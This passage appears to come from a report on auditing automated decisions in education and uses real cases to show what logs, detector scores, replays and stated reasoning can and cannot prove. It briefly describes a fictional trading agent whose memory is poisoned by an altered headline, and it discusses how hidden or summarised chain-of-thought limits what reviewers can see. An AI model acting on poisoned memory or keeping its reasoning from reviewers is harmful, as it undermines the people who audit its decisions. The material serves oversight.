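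The formula did not use students' origin and, as Privacy-Web notes, DUO did not record their migration background. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, it was known by 2010 that staff mainly selected vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch, but this did not lead to a review of the formula. DUO withdrew the formula in June 2023, after press reports of discrimination, and switched to random checks. Investigators still had no hard figures on origin and had to work from surnames and assessments, as Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports.

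The national statistics office, CBS, had the missing data on migration background. The Dutch Ministry of Education's *Overleg CBS-onderzoek in vervolg op de CUB* (2024) records that CBS linked this data to DUO's files at DUO's request. In May 2024, CBS supplied totals for groups of more than ten people, from which nobody could identify a student. The foundation Algorithm Audit then compared the groups at each step of the process. Its *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) covers more than 300,000 grant recipients from five different years, with the main results from 2014.

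| Step | Students with a non-European migration background, compared with students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| The formula labels the student high-risk | 2.0 times as often |
| Staff select the student for a home visit | 6.2 times as often |
| A home visit finds no misuse | 3.0 times as likely to happen to the student |

The staff's choices widened the gap more than the formula did. Even among students the formula labelled high-risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected. A reviewer who examined only the software would have missed much of the problem. Algorithm Audit found no evidence of prejudice among individual officials, and suggested that working instructions, such as one to leave out student housing, might have contributed. It could not determine whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often, partly because DUO's random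 sample was too small.

DUO also lacked a good justification for part of the formula. Its internal review found too little statistical connection between type of education and misuse, according to a document of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage, and announced €61 million in compensation.

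Holstege and colleagues also tested whether a tool could have found the bias without data on origin. The tool repeatedly splits students into clusters, looks for one that the formula labels high-risk unusually often, and checks the result on students it has not yet used. The cluster it found had relatively many vocational students and many who lived near their parents. The formula gave points for both, so the result partly reflected the formula's own criteria. The researchers still needed the CBS figures to connect the cluster to a non-European background. A reviewer without such figures could use the tool to decide where to look, but not to establish discrimination by origin.

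The arrangement with CBS would also suit universities, because the decision-maker never has to see any person's origin. But it works only for large numbers of decisions and cannot explain an individual refusal. It also requires old records. DUO could still supply data from 2014 ten years later, but a university that deleted all its records after six months could not.

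## What log entries and detector scores can prove

A reviewer who has the whole log still has to interpret it. In the invented transfer case, the record of the officer's click includes the words "no document opened". This means only that the university's system did not open a file for the officer in those seven seconds. The officer might have read the syllabus on the community college's website the day before, or might never have read it. To base a finding of fact on the entry, a panel needs to know what event makes the software write it, what else could have produced it, and who can confirm this.

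An entry is evidence of an act only if the act makes the entry more likely. In terms of odds,

odds after seeing the entry = odds before × P(entry | act) / P(entry | no act),

where the vertical bar means "given". If the entry appears just as often when nobody did anything, the fraction is 1 and the entry proves nothing, however exact its time stamp. Panels rarely have figures to put into this formula. The one they most often lack is the last, the rate at which the entry appears in innocent cases.

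### Dartmouth's Canvas logs

In 2021, Dartmouth College's medical school charged 17 students with cheating in remote closed-book exams. The evidence came from Canvas, the platform that held the school's course materials. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (EFF, 2021), the school had confirmed one case of misconduct and then searched a year of Canvas logs for more. It found that students' devices had connected to lecture slides and other files during exams.

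Opening a file creates such an entry, but so can a phone that is logged in to Canvas and refreshes its pages in the background. FIRE, a free speech organisation that took up the case with EFF, quotes an EFF technologist as saying that this happens "even if that device is locked and not in use". A student could be answering a question on a laptop while a phone in their bag loads last month's lecture. EFF found signs of this in the logs it examined. Some entries were recorded in the same second that the student was typing an answer, and most of the files had little to do with the exam.

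A school that searches a year of records is also likely to find entries that resemble signs of cheating by coincidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that it searches 1,000 exam sittings, that students cheated in 10 of them, and that cheating always leaves a log entry. If background syncing leaves a similar entry in 5 percent of the other 990, the search will flag about 50 sittings without cheating along with the 10 with it. Only about one in six flagged sittings would involve cheating, even though the entry is 20 times as likely in a sitting with cheating as in one without.

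Instructure, which makes Canvas, now tells administrators that page views "should not be used to assess academic integrity". It describes the data as a best effort. Entries occasionally go missing or appear twice, and the times recorded for mobile devices can differ from when the views happened.

Canvas keeps a separate log of what students do during a quiz. In a later article, EFF reports that James Madison University in Virginia lowered the grades of students whom this log had marked as "inactive" during an exam. The article also quotes an Instructure employee explaining that Canvas prioritizes saving students' answers over logging events. That is sensible, because a lost answer matters more than a lost log entry, but it means that a student may have been working during a gap in the log.

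The accused students at Dartmouth were in a weak position to argue any of this. FIRE says EFF's technologists needed fuller logs, which only Dartmouth's administrators could see. On EdTech's *Dartmouth cheating debacle* quotes a New York Times report in which students said they had less than 48 hours to respond to the charges and, in some cases, two minutes to make their case at an online hearing. The dean replied to EFF and FIRE that the school was reviewing the cases fairly.

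The school dropped seven cases after students objected. In one of them, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, administrators accepted that "automated Canvas processes are likely to have created the data". The dean dismissed the remaining ten in June 2021, according to *Dartmouth dismisses online cheating allegations against med students* in Becker's Hospital Review. In an email quoted by New Hampshire Public Radio, the dean apologized and cited "new information received from our learning management system provider". The dismissals suggest that the school could have asked the provider before it charged anyone, though they don't prove that all 17 students were innocent. EFF adds that students with access to technical experts got their charges dropped quickly, while the others had to wait.

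Other universities have since warned their staff about such data. Indiana University's *Use of logs and analytics in grading and conflict resolution* calls it inappropriate to cite the logs as objective and accurate records of behaviour. The University System of New Hampshire's *Canvas (myCourses)* rules out using course data alone to confirm dishonesty or intent. But the University of Saskatchewan's *Understanding Canvas Quiz Logs* (2025) recommends using the logs to investigate a student's report of a technical fault, preferably alongside other data.

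Computer records can also support a charge when there is independent evidence. New York University dismissed a nursing student after concluding that somebody else had completed the student's exams in several courses. It relied on computer logs and on what it described as the student's admission to having taken an exam for another student. The judge in *Fisher v New York Univ* (Cohen, 2026) let the dismissal stand. The reported admission concerned a different act from the main charge, so that charge still depended heavily on the logs. The court did not test them because it reviewed only whether the university had followed its rules and had a rational basis for its decision.

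### Login data in the Amsterdam proctoring case

Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam used log data in its own defence. Robin Pocornie, a master's student, took exams at home in 2020–21 under Proctorio, software that uses the webcam to check that a student is present and then monitors the room. She complained that it often failed to detect her face, which she attributed to her dark skin, and that she had to sit with a lamp shining on her.

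In December 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights issued an interim finding that there were enough facts to presume that the Proctorio software had discriminated against a student. PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022) reproduces the Institute's announcement. Both sides agreed that the software had caused her trouble, and academic research had found that face detection generally works less well on darker skin. She could rely on this general research because she had no effective way to examine Proctorio. The university then had ten weeks to show that the software had not discriminated.

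VU had already checked its logs and argued that Pocornie had no more trouble than other students. The Institute found the data incomplete, partly because they lacked a proper comparison between her and the others. The university had not supplied the other students' average login time, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022). Proctorio's maker cited an outside study in its favour, but the Institute could not check it because it was not public.

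The university submitted more evidence before the final ruling in October 2023, and this time the login data helped to clear it. Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023) quotes the Institute's conclusion that Pocornie "did not experience more problems during her exams than other students". She had taken longer to get into one exam and had to restart during it, but the Institute attributed this to other causes, such as a poor internet connection or her glasses.

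Proctorio's *Response to RTL Nieuws* reports that Pocornie got into 14 of her 15 exams within a minute and into the other in two minutes. For the slower login, there was also a transcript of a support chat in which, the company says, she identified her glasses as the problem. The transcript is more informative than the login time because it records a cause for the delay.

These figures don't address part of her complaint. If a student gets in quickly because a lamp is shining in her face, the log records the quick login but not the lamp. Entry times also don't show interruptions after the exam has started. Proctorio also infers, from the absence of other chat transcripts, that she passed the webcam check within two attempts every time. That follows only if the chat always opened when it should have and the company kept every transcript.

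One of the university's own professors wrote its statistical report. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, analysed the report for Pocornie's supporters. Its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) argues that the report did not prove the software fair and that the Institute should have examined how the software worked in general. The Institute had a narrower question to answer, and a comparison with other students was the right evidence for it. Testing whether Proctorio works less well on dark skin would require comparing login times by skin colour. A university is unlikely to have records of skin colour, just as DUO was unlikely to have records of its students' migration background. The Institute said that its ruling did not exclude discrimination in other situations.

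It did find that the university discriminated in handling the complaint, which VU left for seven months, as Ad Valvas' *‘VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint’* reports.

### Scores from AI-writing detectors

A login time records something that happened. The law firm Steptoe explains in *AI And Plagiarism In Higher Education* (2026) that a detector's score, by contrast, is an inference from the finished text. An ordinary plagiarism checker compares an essay with a bank of published work and earlier student papers, and when it finds a match, a panel can put the two passages side by side. Text from a chatbot has no original in the bank, so an AI detector looks for patterns such as uniform sentence structure and returns a percentage that the panel cannot trace back to anything the student did.

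It is unclear what a detector's percentage measures. Steptoe describes a score of 85 percent as the likelihood that AI prepared the paper or a passage in it. The OIA refers to Turnitin, a widely used detector, indicating that an essay contained "a high proportion of AI-generated content". A score of 30 percent would mean that a human probably wrote the text if it measures likelihood, but that AI wrote nearly a third of the text if it measures proportion.

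How much a detector score proves also depends on who wrote the essay. Aformeziem's *Catching the wrong students* cites a Stanford study in which seven detectors misclassified more than 61 percent of essays by non-native English writers but were almost always right about native writers. The study is from 2023, and its figures may not hold for current tools. As an invented example with lower error rates, suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, and the detector catches 80 of those. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 900, it makes nine false accusations, and about 90 percent of its flags are right. If it wrongly flags 10 percent, as it might in a group of second-language writers, it makes 90 false accusations, and fewer than half of its flags are right.

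According to Aformeziem, Turnitin's chief product officer has acknowledged that its scores are probabilistic and should not be the sole basis for misconduct proceedings. This position is reasonable, but it leaves a panel to decide how much other evidence it needs, which is difficult without a reliable error rate for students like the one accused. Aformeziem wants universities to stop using detectors as primary evidence until someone has independently validated them, and notes that the University of Waterloo and Curtin University have dropped Turnitin's AI detection. Steptoe would keep detectors for screening and treat a flag as a reason to follow up with the student, which seems defensible provided the follow-up could clear the student.

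### The ombudsman's cases

Several case summaries the OIA published in July 2025 concern follow-ups that went wrong. In case CS072504, Turnitin flagged an international student's assignment. After a viva (oral examination), a misconduct panel found that the student had used AI and colluded with another person. The university said the student had admitted in the viva to using AI to translate and paraphrase.

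The OIA read the transcript, in which the student, who was not a native English speaker, described looking up synonyms on Google. Neither the transcript nor the hearing records contained the admission the panel had reported. The panel had considered the full transcript and still misrepresented it, and the OIA could see this only because the university had kept the student's own words. If the university had kept only the panel's summary, the supposed admission would have looked like the strongest evidence in the file.

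The university's procedures also said it would ask for notes, draft plans and earlier versions, but it did not consider any in this case. It also did not consider whether the detector might be less reliable for a non-native speaker. The OIA partly upheld the complaint and recommended a fresh decision. It accepted the collusion finding as reasonable because the evidence showed that the other person's help went beyond what the written proofreading policy allowed.

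Two other students did supply evidence of how they had worked. One, who had autism, sent the university details of their planning and notes and pointed out that the software had wrongly flagged an earlier essay. The OIA credited the panel with engaging with the essay's substance and comparing it with the student's other work. But the panel had not shared some of this evidence with the student or properly considered the planning material. The university later reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

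The other student's essay contained references that did not exist. This is better evidence than a detector's score because anyone can check whether a source exists, but it can still have an innocent explanation. The student blamed errors in recording a large number of sources, and produced the correct ones along with earlier versions of the essay. The OIA was concerned that the university had not shown why it found this unconvincing, and the university agreed to reconsider.

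Drafts do not prove authorship, because a student can ask a chatbot for a rough draft as easily as for a finished essay. A file's version history is harder to fake, but it has the same difficulties as other logs. For example, a page of text that appears all at once may have come from a chatbot or from the student's own notes in another file.

A viva has limits too. In another case, the university relied on a viva in which a student had shown a poor understanding of the work. The student replied that a long time had passed since they submitted it. The OIA upheld the student's complaint, partly because the viva had tested knowledge of the subject without letting the student explain how they had done the assignment, and partly because the university had shared none of its evidence beforehand.

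### Newby v. Adelphi University

A New York court reached a similar result in January 2026. Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University, had written a history essay with help from a university tutor. Turnitin scored the essay as 100 percent AI-generated, and the professor gave it zero. Newby denied using AI to write it, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which put the chance of AI writing at 0 percent. A panel cannot settle such a conflict by counting the detectors on each side, because it cannot see how any of the scores were calculated.

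The university's integrity officer told Newby that the professor had found him responsible. The next day the professor emailed Newby to express surprise that the officer's team had not made "their own decision" and to encourage him to object. Each seems to have thought the other was deciding. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal, writing that a group of faculty had reviewed the report and found the evidence sufficient.

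In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, the judge (Marber, 2026) annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. The professor's email had undermined the accusation, the officer had ignored the results from the other two detectors, and the university had denied Newby an adviser. The appeal was also not meaningful, because it went to the person who had made the original decision.

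The ruling in Orion Newby's case against Adelphi contains no finding that he did not use AI to cheat, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that it does. The ruling also does not assess the accuracy of any detector. It is useful to other students because it requires a university to consider evidence against a score, but a university that does so may well win. Steptoe contrasts the case with that of a doctoral student whom the University of Minnesota expelled for using AI in an exam. That accusation rested on a change in writing style and on ideas that the course had not covered. A federal court dismissed the student's claim because he had received detailed notice, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence and an appeal.

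### Checks before relying on a log or a score

Severance (2021), in *Cheating and Logs*, a post on a forum for users of the learning platform Sakai, argues that each side of a dispute needs an expert to interpret the logs. Few internal panels can afford two experts, but panels can make most of the following checks themselves.

1. Ask the maker in writing which events create the entry, or what the score measures, in the version that the university was using at the time.
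2. Obtain the full log and give the student the same copy. An extract that covers only the exam cannot reveal whether the same files also synced at four in the morning.
3. Check the clock and the account. Instructure notes that Canvas displays page views in the viewer's local time but exports them in Coordinated Universal Time. In New Hampshire in winter, a page view at 9 a.m. appears in the exported file as 2 p.m., which could put it in the middle of an afternoon exam. A separate column in the file shows whether an administrator was logged in as the student.
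4. Find out how often the entry or score appears in innocent cases. For a log, a staff member can log a phone in to a test account, lock it and see what the platform records. For a detector, the university can run essays from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, preferably by students with a similar language background. If the detector flags none of 60 such essays, its rate of false flags for that group is probably below 5 percent.
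5. Look for evidence of another kind, such as notes, drafts or a prompt conversation about how the student worked. A second detector may respond to the same features of the text as the first, so agreement between the two adds less than it seems to.
6. Write down separately what the record shows and what the panel infers from it, with the reason for rejecting each innocent explanation. At Dartmouth, the first part would have read "a device logged in to the student's account requested this file at 2:14 p.m.", and the panel would then have had to explain how it knew that the student was using the device.

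## Running the decision again

Running a program again is an obvious way to check a decision. Franglen's program at St George's would have given the same score every time, but an agent might not. A reviewer therefore needs to know what stayed the same between runs, and one extra run is rarely enough.

### How a replay works

Suppose the appeal panel in the invented transfer case asks the software provider to replay the refusal. The provider would:

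1. Restore the inputs as they stood on the day: the scanned transcript, the text extracted from it and the credit rule.
2. Load the same model version, instructions and settings.
3. Connect the agent to a store of recorded tool results instead of the internet, so that a request for the syllabus returns the page saved at the time.
4. Run the agent and save a complete new trace.
5. Compare the two traces, starting with the recommendation, then the number of outcomes, which outcomes they were, and finally the wording.

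Two runs may word their reasons differently and still agree on everything that affects the student. They may also make the same recommendation and each count six outcomes, but not the same six, which would be a warning sign.

A replay with recorded tool results tests only the model and its instructions, while a replay with live tools tests the whole service as it works today. If the community college has since posted its 2026 syllabus, a live run might find seven outcomes and recommend the credit. That result wouldn't show whether the agent had misjudged the old syllabus or read the wrong one. A live run can also do damage, for instance by sending a second refusal letter, so the provider should first block every tool that sends or changes anything.

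A recorded replay fails if the agent does something new. If it uses different search terms the second time, the store has no recorded result to return, and the software should stop and report where the runs diverged. Long runs will often diverge. If each of 30 model calls has a 98 percent chance of matching the original, the chance that all of them match is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 percent. It is often simpler to replay one step by giving the model the exact text it received when it compared the syllabuses.

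Few research systems keep enough for a full replay, at least in finance, where auditors face the same problem. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed studies of agents that trade in financial markets and checked whether they recorded five things: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link from each order to the intention behind it, the model version and configuration, and any human intervention. No study recorded more than three. Reasoning was among the most commonly recorded items, although the survey ranks an agent's own account as the weakest kind of evidence. Replays on identical inputs were among the rarest. The researchers call their coding provisional, and commercial products may keep more than research prototypes do.

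The survey also describes trading agents whose memory lasts from one session to the next, a complication not yet present in the invented case. In the survey's fictional example, an agent reads an altered headline on day 1, records that a company's outlook is good, and buys shares because of it on days 3 and 5. A transfer agent with such a memory might store a mistaken note about a college while handling one student's request and use it against another student a month later. To run the second student's decision again, the provider would have to restore the agent's memory as it stood on the day of that decision, as well as the documents.

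### Random choices and rounding

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives "covered" 55 percent and "missing" 45 percent for a learning outcome, repeated runs will produce different answers. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the most probable token. A developer can instead set a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices.

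Neither method is reliable with commercial models. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes results as only "mostly deterministic". Microsoft's *Reproducible output* says that responses can vary even when the seed and the identifier for the server configuration are the same. A user on OpenAI's developer forum reports in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that the company has marked the seed as deprecated in one interface and left it out of the newer one. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, so a provider that builds on it cannot set the temperature to zero.

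Even at zero, rounding can change the result. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why the order of additions changes between identical requests. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the server divides up the additions. A student's result can therefore depend on how busy the server was. The numerical differences are tiny, but if two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that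 token.

The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so the difference is harmless. A similar split between "covered" and "missing" would matter in the transfer case, where the refusal depends on one outcome.

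To fix this, the researchers rewrote the operations that add up numbers so that they add them in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The fix slowed the server. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one.

SGLang, a free, open-source program for running language models, now has an optional deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this mode produced the same output in all 50 trials of each test, while the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs.

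Commercial services have been slower to adopt it. tianpan.co's *The deterministic seed your provider treated as a hint not a contract* (2026), an engineer's blog post from June, says that no major provider had built the fix into its general-purpose service. OpenAI's changelog lists no such option among its releases from July to late November 2026. A university should assume that its provider cannot repeat a decision exactly unless the provider runs an open model on its own machines. Even then, the provider would have to keep the same software version and type of chip, because results can differ between versions and between chips.

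### Updates, retired models and changed pages

A model's name may not be enough to show which model made a decision. OpenAI's name "chat-latest" refers to whichever model ChatGPT's subscribers currently use, and the company updated it on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. If a log contains only that name, the reviewer has to work out the model from the date.

A model can also change under a more specific name. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images, without changing their names. If the invented agent had used one of them to read a scanned transcript on 23 September, it might have misread a grade, and a replay in October might have read the same scan correctly. A panel that did not know about the fix could easily conclude that the first reading was a random error. OpenAI announced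 the fix and advised customers to retry affected work, so an attentive provider could have found every transcript its agent read in those three days.

The provider's own product also changes. In Internet Policy Review's *University AI updates need renewed academic approval*, Biranchi Poudyal (2026) imagines a tool that a university approved for drafting feedback. After an update, the tool also proposes grades, which the lecturer confirms with a click. Poudyal argues that an update should require a new academic approval, separate from any assessment required under the EU AI Act, if it changes a tool's educational purpose, its influence on assessment or the human oversight of it. This seems right, although requiring approval for minor updates as well would be excessive. The approval would give a reviewer useful evidence of what the tool was supposed to do on a given date.

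The old model eventually becomes unavailable. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, at least three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only about two weeks for previews. It may give less notice for safety or legal reasons. The version of GPT-5 from 7 August 2025 will shut down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. A version of GPT-4o from May 2024 lasted 29 months.

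A complaint from a student in England could reach the OIA 16 months after the decision, so the model may have been shut down before the ombudsman first asks about it. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated access after the shutdown date, but a university can hardly rely on this for a single appeal. Running the case on the replacement model would give a second opinion but would not reproduce the original decision. It would be better for the provider to rerun every case still under appeal during the notice period and save the results.

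The documents can change before the model does, so a replay without saved copies may use a different syllabus. The date can also be an input. OpenAI now offers developers an experimental setting, off by default, that regularly gives an agent the current time. With it on, an agent that replayed an autumn decision in spring might well treat the same syllabus as more out of date.

### What 100 runs can show

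Suppose the provider restores everything it can and replays the comparison of the two courses 100 times. The agent refuses the credit in 83 runs and grants it in 17. The best estimate of the refusal rate is 83 percent, but another 100 runs would probably give a slightly different figure. A common way to calculate the range of plausible values is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

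Here p is the share of refusals (0.83), n is the number of runs (100), and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The resulting interval is 74 to 89 percent. The table shows how the interval changes with the number of runs.

| Refusals | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 83 of 100 | 83% | 74% to 89% |
| 830 of 1,000 | 83% | 81% to 85% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 96% to 100% |

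Ten runs are too few to show even that the agent usually refuses. A hundred would cost less than $10 at OpenAI's standard price for GPT-6.1 Sol if each uses 8,000 tokens, as assumed earlier.

The interval covers only random variation between runs. It assumes that the runs are independent and that the system is the one that made the original decision. If the developer has since changed the model, the 83 percent describes the current version. The provider should also spread the runs over different times of day, because server load can affect the answers. A fully deterministic system would give the same answer on every run, so a reviewer would learn more from tests that change an input.

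The 83 percent measures how stable the decision is, not how likely the refusal is to be correct. If the agent reads the wrong syllabus, it could refuse in all 100 runs and be wrong every time. *Replayable Financial Agents*, an experiment described by Ren and colleagues, reran agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times across three finance tasks. Small models gave almost perfectly repeatable answers, but only 20 to 42 percent of those answers were accurate. The most advanced models repeated themselves 50 to 96 percent of the time, and their accuracy varied. No model was both highly repeatable and highly accurate.

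An unstable decision is still a good reason for a person to look at the case. In this example, another run would have given the student the credit about one time in six, and a refusal that depends on which run the student got is hard to defend. The panel should also check how the runs differed. If the 17 favourable runs all counted outcome 3 as covered, the panel could ask a statistician about that outcome instead of the whole course.

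The provider could look for such cases before anyone appeals by running each comparison five times and sending split results to a person. At a refusal rate of 83 percent, all five runs would agree about 39 percent of the time (0.83⁵ + 0.17⁵), so this check would catch the case about 61 percent of the time. It would miss errors that the agent makes every time.

### How much marks vary

An exam body can measure consistency in the same way, by having a model mark the same scripts repeatedly. Measurements from other tasks suggest the variation may be large enough to matter. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025) tested five commercially hosted models on eight tasks, with ten runs each and settings meant to make the output repeatable. Accuracy varied by up to 15 percent between runs, and no model gave consistent results on every task.

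These figures don't apply directly to essays, because a mark on a long scale can change by a point without much consequence, whereas an answer to a factual question is either right or wrong. As with validity, an exam body would need figures for its own papers. Williamson treats the reliability of marks as an empirical question even for systems that always return the same mark for the same answer.

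The effect on students depends mostly on how close they are to a grade boundary. Suppose a model's marks for one essay average 61, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the marks follow a bell curve, about 16 percent of runs will give 59 or less, and the student will miss a boundary of 60. An essay that averages 68 with the same variation will almost never miss it. Taking the rounded average of four runs would halve the standard deviation and cut the first student's risk to about 2 percent. Averaging would not correct the marks of a model that consistently undervalued a certain kind of essay.

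Repeated marking also needs a baseline, because human examiners disagree too. A fair test would have two examiners mark the same scripts independently, then measure whether the model's marks differ between runs, and from the examiners' marks, by more than the examiners' marks differ from each other.

### The Massachusetts essays

A recent failure of automated marking was discovered without anyone rerunning the scoring. Massachusetts uses software to score most essays in its state school tests, the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS). The software learns from essays that people have scored, and people also score 10 percent of the essays as a check. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that a temporary technical fault in summer 2025 gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 school districts.

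A teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some pupils' scores did not fit their essays. The district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, thought one score was off by one point and another by two. A third essay had received zero out of seven, and she rated it a six.

The correction was possible because the state releases preliminary results to districts and gives them time to report problems. The school could compare the pupils' essays with their scores and judge them against a published rubric. The state education department's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* describes the rubric for these grades, which gives up to four points for ideas and up to three for the conventions of English. The testing contractor, Cognia, then investigated and had the affected essays rescored. It must have kept the essays and been able to identify which ones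 the fault had affected. The state says the problem was resolved in early August.

The 10 percent check should arguably have found the fault first. If the state chose the 75,000 checked essays at random, about 140 of them would have been affected by it. But that is fewer than one in 500, too few to change the overall rate of agreement much. A check for large differences on individual essays, such as a zero from the software and a six from a person, might have worked better.

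Rerunning the software soon after the error might have repeated the error if the fault was still present, or shown nothing wrong if it had passed. In either case, a person who read the essay could see the problem.

### Rescoring in Texas

In Texas, the dispute is about the software's ordinary performance. The state scores written answers in its STAAR school tests with an automated engine that likewise learns from human scores. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains that at least a quarter of the answers then go to human scorers, including unusual answers and those where the engine has low confidence. When a person scores an answer, that score counts. A parent or district can ask for a human rescore, which costs $50 if the score stays the same, and the agency does not lower scores on review.

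The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) gives the results of these requests. The statewide figures run to late July 2025, when the agency was still reviewing some requests.

| Tests sent for rescoring | Number | Share with a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2024 | More than 4,600 | About 43% |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% |
| Dallas, third grade only, 2025 | About 450 | 85% |
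| Alpine, a small rural district, 2025 | 79 | About 37% |
| All of Texas, 2025 | About 21,600 | 28% |

At one Dallas high school, seven students who had failed their English test passed with the higher scores, which spared some of them a remedial class.

However, the table doesn't show how often the engine is wrong. Districts mostly send in answers they think deserve more points, and the scores can only rise. Suppose two equally careful people would disagree on 40 percent of essays, with the second score higher in half of those cases. Under the Texas rule, 20 percent of the scores would go up and none would go down, even if a person had given every original score. The third-grade results are much harder to explain this way, because nearly 40 percent of those scores rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale.

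Several districts went to court over the state's school ratings, which depend partly on these scores. They lost in the Texas Fifteenth Court of Appeals in July 2025 (*Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District*). The court held that a rescore shows whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". This is correct for a single essay. But if many essays were picked at random and rescored, and scores could fall as well as rise, a consistent difference in one direction would be good evidence of a problem.

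The agency already has most of what such a test requires. It holds both an engine score and a human score for at least a quarter of all answers, and could compare them by grade after setting aside the answers that the engine referred to human scorers as doubtful. The districts asked for detailed score data, but the court considered the request too broad because it could have involved millions of scores. One judge would have allowed a more limited search for evidence. The districts called no testing expert, while the state's experts supported the engine in 160 pages of testimony. The court therefore found that the districts had no competent evidence against the engine.

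The Texas Education Agency also let districts view only the essays that had scored zero, according to its *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses*, to keep the questions secure for future use. Security is a legitimate concern, but under this rule a district couldn't have spotted an essay that received three points and deserved seven.

A request for rescoring also needs a record. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports that in 2025 Arlington's school ratings came out without the results of 4,370 rescoring requests. FOX 4's *Arlington ISD claims error with TEA caused lower-than-expected school ratings* reports that the requests missed a deadline because of a submission error, and that the district cited receipts as proof that it had filed on time.

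A larger correction in 2026 involved short typed answers, such as a single word or number, which the engine had not scored. The Texas Tribune reported in September that about 27,200 students had gained credit after experts reviewed these answers. The experts could, for example, accept "ferst" where the expected answer was "first". Because the agency reviewed the answers itself, students got the credit without having to request it or risk $50.

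## Whether an agent's stated reasoning explains its decision

Experts can correct a pupil's score by rereading the answers, without finding out why the software got it wrong. A panel that wants to know the cause will probably turn first to the agent's stated reasoning, the text in which a model gives its reasons before or after its answer. The invented transfer case may have two such texts, the chain of thought (the working the model wrote before it counted six outcomes) and the paragraph of reasons it drafted at step 5 for the refusal letter. Either could read well without showing what determined the result. The degree to which stated reasoning shows this is called its faithfulness.

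### What a reviewer can see

A panel that opens the trace may find no chain of thought. Anthropic shows developers a summary and tells them that what they see is "never the raw chain of thought". On many models, the default setting omits even the summary and returns an empty field. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* names Claude Mythos Preview as one model for which developers must request summaries.

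Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy of the full text, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), a guide from Amazon Web Services. A provider that saves the whole response may therefore hold reasoning it cannot read. Anthropic could presumably decrypt it, but an appeal panel has no right to demand this.

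A separate model writes the summary, and AWS's *Extended thinking* says that model's instructions may change, so the same reasoning could produce a different summary a month later. Customers are billed for the full reasoning but receive only the summary, so the bill gives a reviewer a rough idea of how much was left out. If the provider paid for 3,000 tokens of output at one step, and the summary and answer total 300, most of what the model wrote is missing from the trace.

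OpenAI has a similar policy. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that users of OpenAI's older models o3 and o4-mini see only a summary of the reasoning, "for safety". Vercel, which passes developers' requests on to many models, also offers summaries as an option, and its current documentation uses GPT-6 Astra as the example. However, a reply that appears to come from OpenAI staff, in the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, confirms that o3 sometimes left the summary out, particularly when a request included tools, as an agent's requests usually do.

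Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the main exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how developers can read the full reasoning of the company's open-weight model, and adds that its hosted models will not offer this for now. A provider that runs such a model itself can save its full reasoning.

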